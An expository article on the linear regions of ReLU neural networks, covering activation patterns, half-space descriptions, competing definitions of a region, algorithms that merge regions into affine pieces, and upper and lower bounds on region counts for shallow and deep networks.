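# Listing every linear region of a ReLU network: how many there are, how to find them, and what the list explains

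## How a ReLU network becomes a finite list of affine functions

A ReLU network is a neural network whose units apply the rectified linear function, ReLU(u) = max(0, u). Every such network computes a continuous function that divides the input space into finitely many polyhedra, called linear regions. On each region, the output is an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant. Two papers from 2014 made the number of regions a standard measure of how complicated a function a network can express, and several groups have since written algorithms that list the regions (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025, *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*).

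A complete list has one row per region, containing the inequalities that bound the region and the affine formula that applies inside it. With this list, one can compute every output of the network without its weights. Authors define "region" in several non-equivalent ways. The list can be extremely long, but computing a single row takes only matrix multiplication and some linear programming.

### Fixing the pattern removes the nonlinearity

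A feedforward network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds up the products and a constant (its bias), and applies ReLU to the sum. This sum is the neuron's preactivation. The last layer is the output layer, which usually has no ReLU, and the others are hidden layers. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, a survey of the field by Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023), calls a neuron active on an input if its output is positive and inactive if its output is zero.

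A network with three hidden neurons is enough to show every step:

f(x, y) = ReLU(ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 1).

The first hidden layer has two neurons, which compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(y). The second has one neuron, which adds those two numbers, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU again. The output layer passes the result on unchanged.

The activation pattern of an input records which hidden neurons are active on it, with 1 for active and 0 for inactive. For the input (3, −2), the first neuron outputs 3, the second outputs 0 and the third outputs ReLU(3 + 0 − 1) = 2, so the pattern is 101.

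Once the pattern is known, ReLU stops being a nonlinear function. For an active neuron it multiplies the preactivation by 1, and for an inactive neuron it multiplies it by 0. What remains is a chain of affine maps, and a chain of affine maps is itself one affine map. To compute it, let Wₖ and bₖ be the weight matrix and the bias vector of layer k, with m hidden layers and layer m + 1 as the output layer. Let Dₖ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron of layer k and a 0 for each inactive one. Start with M₀ equal to the identity matrix and c₀ equal to zero, and for each hidden layer compute

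Mₖ = Dₖ Wₖ Mₖ₋₁

cₖ = Dₖ (Wₖ cₖ₋₁ + bₖ).

For every input x with this pattern, the outputs of layer k are then Mₖ x + cₖ. The output layer gives the final matrix and constant:

T = Wₘ₊₁ Mₘ and t = Wₘ₊₁ cₘ + bₘ₊₁.

The matrix T is Wₘ₊₁ Dₘ Wₘ ⋯ D₁ W₁, the product of the weight matrices with the rows of inactive neurons set to zero. The constant t is the sum of the active neurons' biases, each carried forward through the later layers. Stargalla and colleagues compute both in a single matrix product by attaching each bias vector to its weight matrix as an extra column and adding a bottom row of zeros ending in a 1.

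For the pattern 101, D₁ keeps the first neuron and deletes the second, so the first layer outputs (x, 0). The third neuron's preactivation is x + 0 − 1, and because the neuron is active, it outputs x − 1. So T = (1, 0) and t = −1. At (3, −2) the formula gives 2, which matches the direct computation.

That calculation used only the pattern of the input (3, −2), so all inputs with the pattern 101 share the formula x − 1. A network with n hidden neurons has at most 2ⁿ patterns, so the list of formulas is finite.

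### The polyhedron that belongs to a pattern

A formula is of little use without the set of inputs to which it applies. That set, the activation region of the pattern, comes out of the same calculation. If an input has the prescribed pattern up to layer k − 1, the preactivations of layer k are

zₖ(x) = Wₖ (Mₖ₋₁ x + cₖ₋₁) + bₖ,

which is again affine in x. A neuron in layer k is then active exactly when its entry of zₖ(x) is greater than zero, and inactive when the entry is at most zero. Stargalla and colleagues turn this into an induction over the layers. The preactivations of the first layer do not depend on the pattern at all, so its inequalities are correct as they stand, and each later layer inherits correct inputs from the one before. The inputs with a given pattern are thus exactly the solutions of a system of linear inequalities, one for each hidden neuron.

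The solutions of finitely many linear inequalities form a polyhedron, which may be bounded or unbounded. It is convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. Each inequality confines the input to one side of a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), so the system is called a half-space description or H-representation. Because "active" means strictly positive, some of the inequalities are strict, and a region can contain one of its edges but not another. Huchette and colleagues make every inequality non-strict, so neighbouring regions overlap along their common boundary. Both formulas give the same output there because the function is continuous.

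Half-space descriptions taken directly from a network are usually much longer than necessary. Stargalla and colleagues work through a network with two inputs and six hidden neurons that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). For the pattern 110110, the six inequalities are x > 0, y > 0, −y ≤ 0, y − x > 0, y > 0 and 0 ≤ 0. Together, x > 0 and y − x > 0 imply the other four, which are therefore redundant and can be deleted without changing the region.

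The number of redundant inequalities grows with the network. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, prove that the regions of a fully connected ReLU network with d inputs have at most 2d facets on average. A facet is a flat piece of a region's boundary with one dimension less than the region. The bound holds for any width and depth, and for all weights outside a set of probability zero. In their trained networks with four inputs and four hidden layers of 16 neurons, the average was 7.85 facets. Each region in these networks starts with 64 inequalities, so about 56 were redundant on average.

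Redundant inequalities can be found with linear programs (LPs), which maximise a linear function under linear inequalities and which standard solvers handle efficiently. To test the inequality a·x ≤ b, the LP relaxes it to a·x ≤ b + 1, keeps all the others, and maximises a·x. If the maximum exceeds b, the inequality bounds the region. If not, the others already enforce it. Each redundant inequality must be deleted before the next is tested, because two identical inequalities each make the other appear redundant. *ReLU Neural Networks, Polyhedral Decompositions, and Persistent Homology* (2023) repeats the test and deletes redundant inequalities as it goes.

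Linear programs can also determine whether a region exists. Any string of zeros and ones yields a formula and a system of inequalities, but the system may have no solution, in which case no input has that pattern. The procedure of Stargalla and colleagues first replaces each "greater than" with "at least" and checks that some input satisfies the resulting system. Then, for each neuron that should be active, it maximises the preactivation over all such inputs. The string is the pattern of some input exactly when every one of these maxima is positive. Further linear programs give the dimension of the region, which distinguishes regions with an interior from lines or points. The running time is polynomial in the size of the network. *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow* (2023) shows that if the inequalities of one layer have no solution, the whole region is empty, so checking part of the system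 is sometimes enough.

A single row is therefore cheap, and the expense lies in the number of strings one might have to try.

### The three-neuron network written out in full

Of the 2³ = 8 strings for three neurons, one, 001, is impossible. It requires the third neuron to be active, but it also requires x ≤ 0 and y ≤ 0, which make both first-layer outputs zero and the third preactivation −1. The linear program that maximises this preactivation therefore returns −1, and we discard the string because the maximum is not positive. Huchette and colleagues describe the same effect in a network with two layers of two neurons. Where the whole first layer is inactive, the second layer receives the same input everywhere, so only one second-layer pattern can occur there.

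The seven remaining strings all occur, each on a region with an interior.

| Pattern | Inequalities from the three neurons | After deleting redundant ones | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0, −1 ≤ 0 | x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0 | 0 |
| 100 | x > 0, y ≤ 0, x − 1 ≤ 0 | 0 < x ≤ 1, y ≤ 0 | 0 |
| 010 | x ≤ 0, y > 0, y − 1 ≤ 0 | x ≤ 0, 0 < y ≤ 1 | 0 |
| 110 | x > 0, y > 0, x + y − 1 ≤ 0 | x > 0, y > 0, x + y ≤ 1 | 0 |
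| 101 | x > 0, y ≤ 0, x − 1 > 0 | x > 1, y ≤ 0 | x − 1 |
| 011 | x ≤ 0, y > 0, y − 1 > 0 | x ≤ 0, y > 1 | y − 1 |
| 111 | x > 0, y > 0, x + y − 1 > 0 | x > 0, y > 0, x + y > 1 | x + y − 1 |

The table describes the network completely, because every point of the plane satisfies the inequalities of exactly one row, and the last column of that row gives the output. For example, the point (0.4, 0.3) lies in the small triangle of row 110, where the output is 0.

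The table has seven activation regions but only four distinct affine functions: 0, x − 1, y − 1 and x + y − 1. The four regions with output 0 together form one convex set, the points with x ≤ 1, y ≤ 1 and x + y ≤ 1. When an input crosses a boundary inside that set, a neuron switches on or off but the output formula stays the same. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) makes the general point that an activation region is the largest set of inputs with one activation pattern, but not always the largest set around an input on which the network is linear. This network has seven regions under the first definition and four under the second.

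The third neuron's boundary bends, which no boundary in a single-layer network can do. The two first-layer neurons have straight boundaries, the lines x = 0 and y = 0. The third neuron switches where ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) = 1. From the left, this boundary follows the horizontal line y = 1 to the point (0, 1), runs diagonally to (1, 0), then goes straight down along x = 1. Both corners lie on the axes because a first-layer neuron switches there, which changes the formula for the third preactivation. Where x and y are both positive, the preactivation is x + y − 1. Crossing the x-axis downwards switches the second neuron off, so the preactivation becomes x − 1. The boundary is therefore straight on each side of the axis, but its slope changes at the crossing.

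A neuron's bent hyperplane is the set of network inputs at which the neuron switches between active and inactive. *Toric geometry of ReLU neural networks* (2025) defines it, for a neuron in a later layer, as the preimage of a flat hyperplane. The neuron cuts the space of its own inputs along a flat surface, and tracing that surface back through the earlier layers to the network's input bends it. Gaines and Bi point out that a bent hyperplane, unlike a flat one, can intersect itself or consist of several disconnected pieces. An output layer without ReLU adds no boundary.

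In degenerate cases, the boundary can have area. If the constant in the example were 0 instead of −1, the third preactivation would be exactly zero wherever x and y are both negative, so the boundary would fill that quadrant. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness* (2020) gives a similar example. *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* (2022) notes that this happens with probability zero. This result requires biases. In a network without them, any input that switches off a whole layer makes every later preactivation exactly zero, and small changes to the weights do not prevent this. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026), which treats networks without biases, therefore allows a preactivation to be positive, negative or identically zero on a cell. The cells there are all cones,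 with no bounded pieces like the triangle in the table.

### Which networks have such a list

The construction requires that each nonlinear unit apply one of finitely many affine formulas, selected by linear inequalities, and that everything between those units be affine. Many networks other than plain ReLU networks meet both conditions.

- **Leaky ReLU** multiplies negative preactivations by a small constant instead of 0. That constant takes the place of the 0 in the diagonal matrix, and nothing else changes.
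- **Max-pooling**, which outputs the largest of several numbers, needs a pattern that records which number was largest. The inequalities then compare the candidates with each other.
- **Convolutions**, the standard layers for images, are ordinary weight matrices with many zeros and repeated entries.
- **Skip connections** add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. With the pattern fixed both are affine in the input, and so is their sum.

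Huchette and colleagues treat convolutional networks as a special case of fully connected ones, and emulate skip connections with extra units that pass a value from layer to layer. They also report a converse due to Arora and colleagues: every continuous piecewise linear function of n variables with a single output can be computed by some ReLU network with at most log₂(n + 1) hidden layers, rounded up. So in principle one can turn any consistent table back into a network. Theorems about the regions do not extend so easily to these architectures. Gaines and Bi prove their facet bound for fully connected networks and say that they cannot yet describe how convolutions and skip connections affect the geometry.

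Softmax, which turns a vector of scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them, is not piecewise linear. This hardly matters when softmax is the last step of a classifier, because the largest score gets the largest probability. We can list the regions of the network up to the scores, then use linear inequalities to split each region according to which score is largest. Huchette and colleagues use this to show that the inputs assigned to any one class form a union of polyhedra.

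Inside a network softmax does rule out the exact method, and today's large language models have it in every standard attention layer. Attention computes weights by applying softmax to scores that depend on the input, then uses them to average vectors that depend on the input too. No finite set of affine formulas reproduces that. The other main components of these models fail as well:

- **GELU** multiplies its input u by the probability that a standard normal variable lies below u. The result is a smooth curve with no kink at which one affine piece could end and the next begin.
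- **SwiGLU** multiplies two functions of the input together. One factor is affine, and the other applies SiLU, also called Swish, the smooth function u · sigmoid(u). *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) notes that the Swish family, which has an adjustable steepness, approaches ReLU at one extreme and becomes u/2 at the other, where SwiGLU can compute the square of its input. Even with an exact ReLU in place of SiLU, the product would in general be piecewise quadratic.
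- **Layer normalisation** and its simpler variant RMSNorm rescale a vector by a measure of its own size. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the entries, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, so the divisor changes with the input.

Early transformers (attention-based networks) had ReLU or GELU in their feed-forward blocks, but gated units have largely replaced both, and SwiGLU is the most widely adopted, according to *Prox* (2026). A ReLU block by itself can be written as a finite list of affine functions, but the transformer around it cannot. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, compares its model's architecture with those of gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and finds that SiLU is the only component they all share. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the transformer design, with new forms of attention. Current image models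 are similar. *ViT-5* (2026) tests SwiGLU in a vision transformer and returns to GELU. These models all have published designs, and closed models are presumably the same.

For a language model, one can still compute an exact matrix for one input at a time. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) does this for Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. In SwiGLU, for example, it freezes the Swish factor at its value for the given input, which leaves an expression linear in the other factor. ReLU doesn't need this, because its multiplier of 0 or 1 is already constant throughout a region. In a language model, the frozen factors change whenever the input does, so the matrix reproduces the output only at the input for which it was computed, and there is no surrounding region to list with it in a table.

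## Deciding what counts as one region

The two 2014 papers that made region counts popular defined a region differently. Pascanu and colleagues counted open sets on which the function is affine, while Montúfar and colleagues counted closed ones, and the two numbers can differ. Stargalla and colleagues reviewed 22 papers, from those two up to work published in 2026, and found six non-equivalent definitions, with half of the papers using more than one.

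The table lists each definition and the number of regions it gives for the two networks from the previous section: the six-neuron network that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)) and the three-neuron network.

| Kind of region | What counts as one region | Six-neuron network | Three-neuron network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs that share one activation pattern | 7 | 7 |
| Proper activation region | An activation region that has an interior | 5 | 7 |
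| Convex region | One cell when we divide the input space into as few convex polyhedra as possible, meeting face to face, with the function affine on each | 4 | 4 |
| Open connected region, or affine piece | A largest open connected set on which the function is affine | 3 | 4 |
| Closed connected region | A largest closed connected set, with an interior, on which the function is affine | 3 | 4 |
| Affine region | All inputs at which the output agrees with one affine function, connected or not, provided they include an open set | 3 | 4 |

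Activation regions, proper or not, depend on the weights, so two networks that compute the same function can have different ones. The other four kinds depend only on the function.

### Where the counts drop

The function max(−y, min(0, −x)) equals 0 in the upper-left quadrant. It equals −x in the wedge between the positive y-axis and the diagonal y = x, and −y everywhere else.

Five of the seven activation patterns occupy regions with an interior: the upper left quadrant, the wedges above and below the diagonal, and the two lower quadrants. The other two each occupy one half of the x-axis. They occur because the first layer has one neuron that computes ReLU(y) and another that computes ReLU(−y). Exactly one of these neurons is active at any point off the x-axis, but both are inactive on it, which gives patterns that occur nowhere else. Counting only regions with an interior excludes the two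 half-lines and reduces the count from 7 to 5.

Three of the remaining five regions have the output −y. Together they fill an angle of 225 degrees around the origin, which is too wide to be convex but can be split into two convex regions, for example by cutting along the negative y-axis. This brings the total to 4. Many other cuts from the origin also give 4 convex regions, so the choice of regions is not unique. If regions don't have to be convex, the −y part needs no cut and the count is 3.

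The last three definitions give the same number of regions here, but different sets. On the positive x-axis, −y is 0, so the closed connected region with output 0 consists of the upper left quadrant plus a line along that axis, between two parts of the −y region.

Such whiskers can change the count. Zanotti (2025), in *Bounds on the Number of Pieces in Continuous Piecewise Affine Functions*, gives the function

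min(y, max(−1, −x), max(3 − 2x, −x)).

Where y is large, the output is −x, −1, 3 − 2x and −x in turn as x increases. Lower down, it is y. This makes five open connected regions, two of them with the formula −x. The segment from (1, −1) to (3, −3) runs through the region with output y, but y equals −x along it. The segment therefore joins the two −x regions into one closed connected set, so there are only four closed connected regions. The point (2, −2), for example, is in the interior of the region with output y but also belongs to the −x region. Chen and colleagues claimed in 2022 that a point in the interior of one closed connected region could not belong to another.

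Stargalla and colleagues give a function for which the last three counts differ. It equals 0 on three sets: the upper left quadrant, the lower right quadrant, and the corner where x and y are both at least 2. Six other formulas each apply on one connected set, so there are nine open connected regions. The two quadrants touch at the origin, so they form a single closed connected region, which reduces the count to eight. The corner touches neither quadrant but has the same formula, so all three sets form one affine region, and there are seven affine regions.

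A collection with the fewest possible open connected pieces can include a piece that could still be enlarged, contrary to a claim by Zanotti. Stargalla and colleagues give the example of an affine function on the plane, where the plane minus one point is a single open connected piece that can be enlarged by adding the point. The conference version of their paper also contained a false lemma about such collections, which ChatGPT flagged when they used it for proofreading. Zanotti's claim and the lemma both become correct if every piece must equal the interior of its closure, which rules out missing points.

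### How far apart the counts can be

For every ReLU network, Stargalla and colleagues show that

affine regions ≤ closed connected regions ≤ open connected regions ≤ convex regions ≤ proper activation regions ≤ activation regions.

The gaps on the left of this chain are bounded. Zanotti proves that a function of d inputs with n distinct affine formulas has at most on the order of nᵈ⁺¹ open connected regions. The graph of each formula is a hyperplane in d + 1 dimensions, and the other n − 1 hyperplanes cut it into at most on the order of nᵈ cells. Over each cell, the function follows that formula either everywhere or nowhere, because a continuous function can change formula only where two graphs meet. The n hyperplanes together have at most on the order of nᵈ⁺¹ cells. Zanotti also constructs functions that come close to this bound, so with two inputs, n formulas can produce nearly n³ regions.

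There is no limit on how many activation regions a network can have for a given number of affine pieces. A first-layer neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero adds a boundary, and so more activation regions, without changing the function. The bends from different neurons can also cancel. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so the network has two proper activation regions but only one affine piece.

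The two counts are still close for typical weights. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that, for all but exceptional choices of weights, most activation regions lie in different affine pieces. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) makes the stronger assumption that the two kinds of region coincide, and notes that earlier work had assumed this without saying so. The two kinds differ mainly when an entire layer is inactive, because the output is then constant regardless of which earlier neurons are active.

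That exception matters in narrow networks. With two hidden layers, each activation region of the first layer can contain one part where the whole second layer is inactive. All these parts have the same constant output, so neighbouring ones merge. If the first layer has n₁ neurons, there are at most 2ⁿ¹ such parts. In *Estimation and Comparison of Linear Regions for ReLU Networks*, Wang (2022) proves upper and lower bounds on the expected number of linear regions for random weights, and this maximum accounts for the gap between them. Wang also sampled 5,000 random networks for each of several arrangements of ten neurons. With five layers of two neurons, the output was often constant everywhere, leaving a single linear region. The three-neuron network above has the same weakness because its last hidden layer is one neuron, which is inactive in four of the seven regions. Treating the counts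 as nearly equal is therefore risky for layers of two or three neurons, although it is reasonable for wide layers.

### Choosing a definition

Algorithms naturally produce proper activation regions, because each region follows from its activation pattern alone. These regions are also the right ones for studying the network as built, for instance to see which neurons switch between two inputs. Regions without an interior usually cause no problems, but programs and theorems may treat them differently. Stargalla and colleagues note that the upper bound of Serra and colleagues (2018) holds for proper activation regions, whereas the solver-based count in the same paper also includes regions without an interior.

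For questions about the function alone, affine pieces are the better choice because they stay the same when the same function is computed with different weights. They also avoid the overlaps that occur between closed connected regions, and each is a union of activation regions, apart from boundary points. Counting affine regions gives only the number of different formulas in the table. Convex regions appear mostly in work that starts from a given function and constructs a network for it. Stargalla and colleagues recommend none of the six definitions in general and ask authors to state which one they use. The choice also affects how hard it is to count the regions.

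### Merging activation regions into affine pieces

A list of activation regions can be turned into a list of affine pieces by discarding the regions with no interior, then merging any two that share a facet and have the same affine function in every output. Lezeau, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Tropical Geometry Framework for Neural Networks*, prove that this gives the correct result. For each affine function, they draw a graph with one node for each polyhedron that has that function and an edge between any two that meet in dimension d − 1 or more. Each connected component is one piece.

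In the six-neuron network, the lower right quadrant borders the lower left quadrant along the negative y-axis and the wedge below the diagonal along the positive x-axis. The lower left quadrant and the wedge touch only at the origin, but they belong to the same piece because the lower right quadrant connects them.

Linear programs can test whether two neighbouring regions share a facet. The test combines the inequalities of both regions, relaxing every "greater than" to "at least". For each inequality, a linear program finds the largest slack, which is the most by which any point in the intersection can exceed the bound. If the largest slack is zero, the inequality holds as an equation on the whole intersection. A non-empty intersection has dimension d minus the number of linearly independent equations, so the regions share a facet exactly when that number is one.

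Wang's algorithm uses a looser rule. It groups activation regions that have the same formula and are "connected to each other", and Stargalla and colleagues point out that any shared boundary point counts as a connection. Wang set out to count closed connected regions, following Montúfar and colleagues, but the rule does not always give that count. If the list contains only regions with an interior, the rule merges the two zero quadrants that touch at the origin and returns 8 for that function, which is the number of closed connected regions. For Zanotti's function it returns 5, the number of open connected regions, because the two −x regions share no boundary point and the segment between them is not in the list.

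Requiring a shared facet is a small fix that makes the algorithm count affine pieces. Lezeau and colleagues make this change in their own layer-by-layer algorithm, which extends Wang's to other activation functions. They add that including suitable lower-dimensional cells would produce closed connected regions instead. Regions with the same formula that touch only at a point or along an edge occur only for special values of the weights, so Wang's published counts for random networks are probably unaffected.

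### Counting pieces of a decision boundary

A network with one output can separate two classes by the output's sign. Its decision boundary, the set of inputs where the output is zero, consists of flat pieces. If we subtract ½ from the output of the three-neuron network, the boundary has three pieces: the line x = 1.5 below the x-axis, the line y = 1.5 to the left of the y-axis, and the diagonal x + y = 1.5 between them. The affine piece where the original output was 0 contributes nothing to the boundary.

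Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023), in *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, count the linear pieces of a classifier's decision boundary exactly. They write the network as a difference F − G, where F and G are each the maximum of finitely many affine functions, so the boundary is where F = G. They then take the maximum of all the affine functions in F and G together, which has creases where two of the functions tie for largest. The decision boundary consists of the creases where a function from F ties with one from G. Earlier methods gave only upper bounds because they found a larger set that contains the boundary.

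The boundary count can change in the opposite direction from the total. Piwek and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 30 neurons to separate two spirals in the plane, and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Network | Boundary pieces | Total pieces | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 2,432 | 50.2% |
| Ordinary training | 377 | 1,915 | 93.6% |
| Training with random noise | 272 | 1,493 | 99.15% |
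| Adversarial training | 259 | 1,241 | 99.35% |

Ordinary training quadrupled the number of boundary pieces and reduced the total number of regions by a fifth. Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause mistakes, led to fewer boundary pieces and more robust classifiers. Piwek and colleagues conclude that training should control the complexity of the boundary rather than the whole function. The spiral results support this only weakly, because adversarial training reduced both counts by similar amounts relative to ordinary training, the total by 35% and the boundary count by 31%. The method counts regions with different activation patterns separately even when their formulas agree, so the totals are not counts of affine pieces.

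### Stating the domain

Every count also depends on which inputs are included. The three-neuron network has seven activation regions and four affine pieces, both in the whole plane and in the box where x and y run from −2 to 2. In the box where both run from −½ to ½, it has four activation regions and one affine piece, on which the output is 0.

A smaller domain can also contain more affine pieces. The function max(0, 1 − |x| − |y|) is 0 outside a diamond around the origin, and the area outside the diamond is one connected piece. In the box with |x| ≤ 2 and |y| ≤ ½, the diamond reaches from top to bottom and splits that area into a left and a right piece. A box cannot split an activation region in this way, because both are convex and the intersection of two convex sets is convex.

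Published counts use very different domains. Hanin and Rolnick's main theorem bounds the average number of activation regions per unit of volume in a cube. Their experiments on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, count the regions that meet an infinite two-dimensional plane through the origin and two training images. Neither figure is the total number of regions in the network. To count the total on a bounded domain, Lezeau and colleagues derive a radius R from the network's formulas such that the box from −R to R in every coordinate meets every linear region.

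## Estimating the number of regions from the architecture

The number of regions can be estimated from the number of inputs and the width of each layer, before running any algorithm to list them. For a network with one hidden layer, a classical formula gives the exact number for almost all weights. For deeper networks, there are only upper and lower bounds on the largest number possible for any weights. Counts in this section cover the whole input space unless a domain is given.

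### One hidden layer

Each neuron in the first layer switches along a hyperplane, so counting that layer's regions means counting the regions that n hyperplanes make in d-dimensional space. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio framed the problem this way in *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013), the earlier of the two papers that made region counts popular. Buck published the answer in 1943, and in 1975 Zaslavsky gave a general theory that also covers hyperplanes in special positions.

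To derive the formula, add the hyperplanes one at a time. Suppose they are in general position, so that none are parallel and no more than d of them meet at a point, and let R(n, d) be the number of regions. The first n − 1 hyperplanes make R(n − 1, d) regions. They also cut the new hyperplane, which is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions, into R(n − 1, d − 1) pieces. Each of these pieces splits one existing region in two, so

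R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1).

In the plane, for example, three lines make 7 regions. A fourth line crosses the other three at three points, which divide it into four pieces, so the total rises to 11.

Let C(n, i) be the number of ways to choose i things out of n. These numbers follow the same kind of rule, C(n, i) = C(n − 1, i) + C(n − 1, i − 1). Since zero hyperplanes leave one region, the solution is

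R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d).

A layer of 16 neurons with 4 inputs therefore makes 1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820 = 2,517 regions. The other 63,019 of the 2¹⁶ conceivable patterns never occur.

Hyperplanes with randomly drawn weights and biases are in general position with probability 1, so almost every one-layer network has exactly R(n, d) regions. If every neuron has a nonzero outgoing weight, the output formula changes at every hyperplane, so R(n, d) is also the number of affine pieces.

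When n is much larger than d, the count grows roughly like nᵈ/d!. When n is at most d, the sum contains every C(n, i) and equals 2ⁿ, so every pattern occurs. This is because, if the weight vectors of the n neurons are linearly independent, we can choose an input that produces any given preactivations, with any combination of signs.

Image networks usually have more inputs than first-layer neurons. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so a first layer of 100 neurons produces 2¹⁰⁰ regions, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion regions per second, listing them would take about 40 trillion years. Later layers can only subdivide these regions, so a deep network with the same first layer has at least as many activation regions.

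That figure covers all of 784-dimensional space, where a pixel can have any value, even a negative one. Some of the patterns may not occur in the box where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The number is much smaller on a low-dimensional slice. A network restricted to a plane is a ReLU network whose two inputs are the plane's coordinates, so the same 100 neurons make at most R(100, 2) = 5,051 regions there. On a line they make at most 101.

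Hyperplanes in special positions make fewer regions. One case that matters for deep networks is when the vectors perpendicular to the n hyperplanes span only r dimensions. Moving at right angles to all these vectors never crosses a hyperplane, so we can count regions within the r dimensions they span, and there are at most R(n, r). If all the hyperplanes are parallel, for instance, r is 1 and there are at most n + 1 regions.

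### How depth multiplies regions

With one input, n neurons in a single layer produce at most n + 1 pieces. Several layers can do far better, as the tent map shows:

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½).

Between 0 and ½, only the first term is nonzero, so T(x) = 2x, which rises from 0 to 1. Between ½ and 1, T(x) = 2x − 4x + 2 = 2 − 2x, which falls back to 0. So T maps each half of the interval from 0 to 1 onto the whole interval.

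Applying T again gives T(T(x)), which has four pieces, with new corners where T(x) = ½, at x = ¼ and x = ¾. Each further application doubles the number of pieces, because the values on each piece run all the way between 0 and 1. They pass ½ exactly once, and T splits the piece in two there. After k applications there are 2ᵏ pieces, with slopes alternating between 2ᵏ and −2ᵏ.

Each application needs only two neurons. If their outputs are g = ReLU(x) and h = ReLU(x − ½), the next layer's weights can include 2g − 4h, so no extra neuron is needed. A network with k layers of two neurons therefore has 2ᵏ pieces. Ten such layers produce 1,024 pieces with 20 neurons, while a single layer would need 1,023 neurons. This is the idea behind a 2015 result by Telgarsky, whose networks alternate between layers of one and two neurons, according to Huchette and colleagues.

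The pieces don't have to be equally long. Huchette and colleagues give an example with four neurons per layer, where the first layer's zigzag has corners at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9. Each of its four pieces covers the full output range from 0 to 1, so L layers produce 4ᴸ pieces.

*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) proves the exact maximum number of regions for networks with one input and at least three neurons in every layer. The maximum is (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)⋯(nₘ + 1), where n₁ to nₘ are the widths of the m hidden layers, so three layers of four neurons can produce 125 regions. An earlier construction reached only 4 × 4 × 5 = 80 because all neurons in a layer were inactive on part of the input line, and later layers could not divide that part further. Serra and colleagues choose weights that avoid this.

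With several inputs, a network can fold each coordinate separately. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) compares this to folding a sheet of paper. Suppose a network has two inputs and two layers of four neurons. In the first layer, two neurons fold the horizontal coordinate in half and the other two fold the vertical one, so four squares of the input space land on top of each other. The second layer draws four lines across the folded square, dividing it into R(4, 2) = 11 regions. Unfolding copies this pattern into all four squares, giving 44 regions in total. A single layer of eight neurons makes at most R(8, 2) = 37.

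In general, divide the neurons of each layer except the last into d equal groups, one for each input, and ignore any left over. Each group has ⌊nₖ/d⌋ neurons, where the brackets mean rounding down, and folds its coordinate that many times. If every layer has at least d neurons, some choice of weights therefore gives at least

⌊n₁/d⌋ᵈ × ⌊n₂/d⌋ᵈ × ⋯ × ⌊nₘ₋₁/d⌋ᵈ × R(nₘ, d)

regions. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025) writes out formulas for the layers of this construction, which the original proof describes as a procedure. For a fixed number of inputs and a fixed width greater than d, the bound grows exponentially with the number of layers when the width is at least 2d. With one layer, the number of regions grows only like a power of the number of neurons.

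The 2013 paper by Pascanu and colleagues had the same formula without the exponents d. For two layers of four neurons, it gives 2 × 11 = 22 regions, fewer than the 37 of the single layer, so it showed an advantage for depth only in larger networks. Serra and colleagues improved the 2014 bound by replacing each ⌊nₖ/d⌋ with ⌊nₖ/d⌋ + 1, provided every layer has at least 3d neurons. For two inputs and two layers of six neurons, this raises the guaranteed number of regions from 198 to 352.

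Montúfar and colleagues point out that these constructions don't need exact weights. Every region has positive volume, so a small enough change to the weights cannot make it disappear. Randomly drawn weights therefore have some chance of producing as many regions, although it may be extremely small.

*Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (2026) proves that two hidden layers are enough to represent any continuous piecewise linear function exactly, which improves on the logarithmic depth of Arora and colleagues' construction. But the two layers may have to be wide, and a deeper network can use fewer neurons. For example, a network with one input and two hidden layers needs at least 62 neurons to make 1,024 pieces, while the ten-layer tent network makes them with 20.

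### Upper bounds for deep networks

The simplest upper bound, which Montúfar and colleagues stated in 2014, is the number of conceivable patterns, 2ᴺ for N hidden neurons. It ignores the geometry, so it gives 65,536 instead of 2,517 for the single layer of 16 neurons above.

A better upper bound applies the hyperplane formula layer by layer. Inside a region of the earlier layers, the next layer receives an affine function of the input, so each of its neurons switches along a hyperplane, and the layer can cut the region into at most R(nₖ, d) parts. Multiplying these numbers over all layers gives a bound that Raghu and colleagues used implicitly in 2017. If all m layers have width n, the bound grows like nᵈᵐ for fixed input dimension d. The number of regions in the folding construction grows at the same rate in n, so for fixed depth and input dimension the upper and lower bounds differ only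 by a constant factor.

Montúfar tightened the product in the same year by taking narrow layers into account. If an early layer has only three neurons, everything after it depends on three numbers, however many inputs the network has. Let dₖ be the smallest of d, n₁, …, nₖ. Then there are at most

R(n₁, d₁) × R(n₂, d₂) × ⋯ × R(nₘ, dₘ)

regions.

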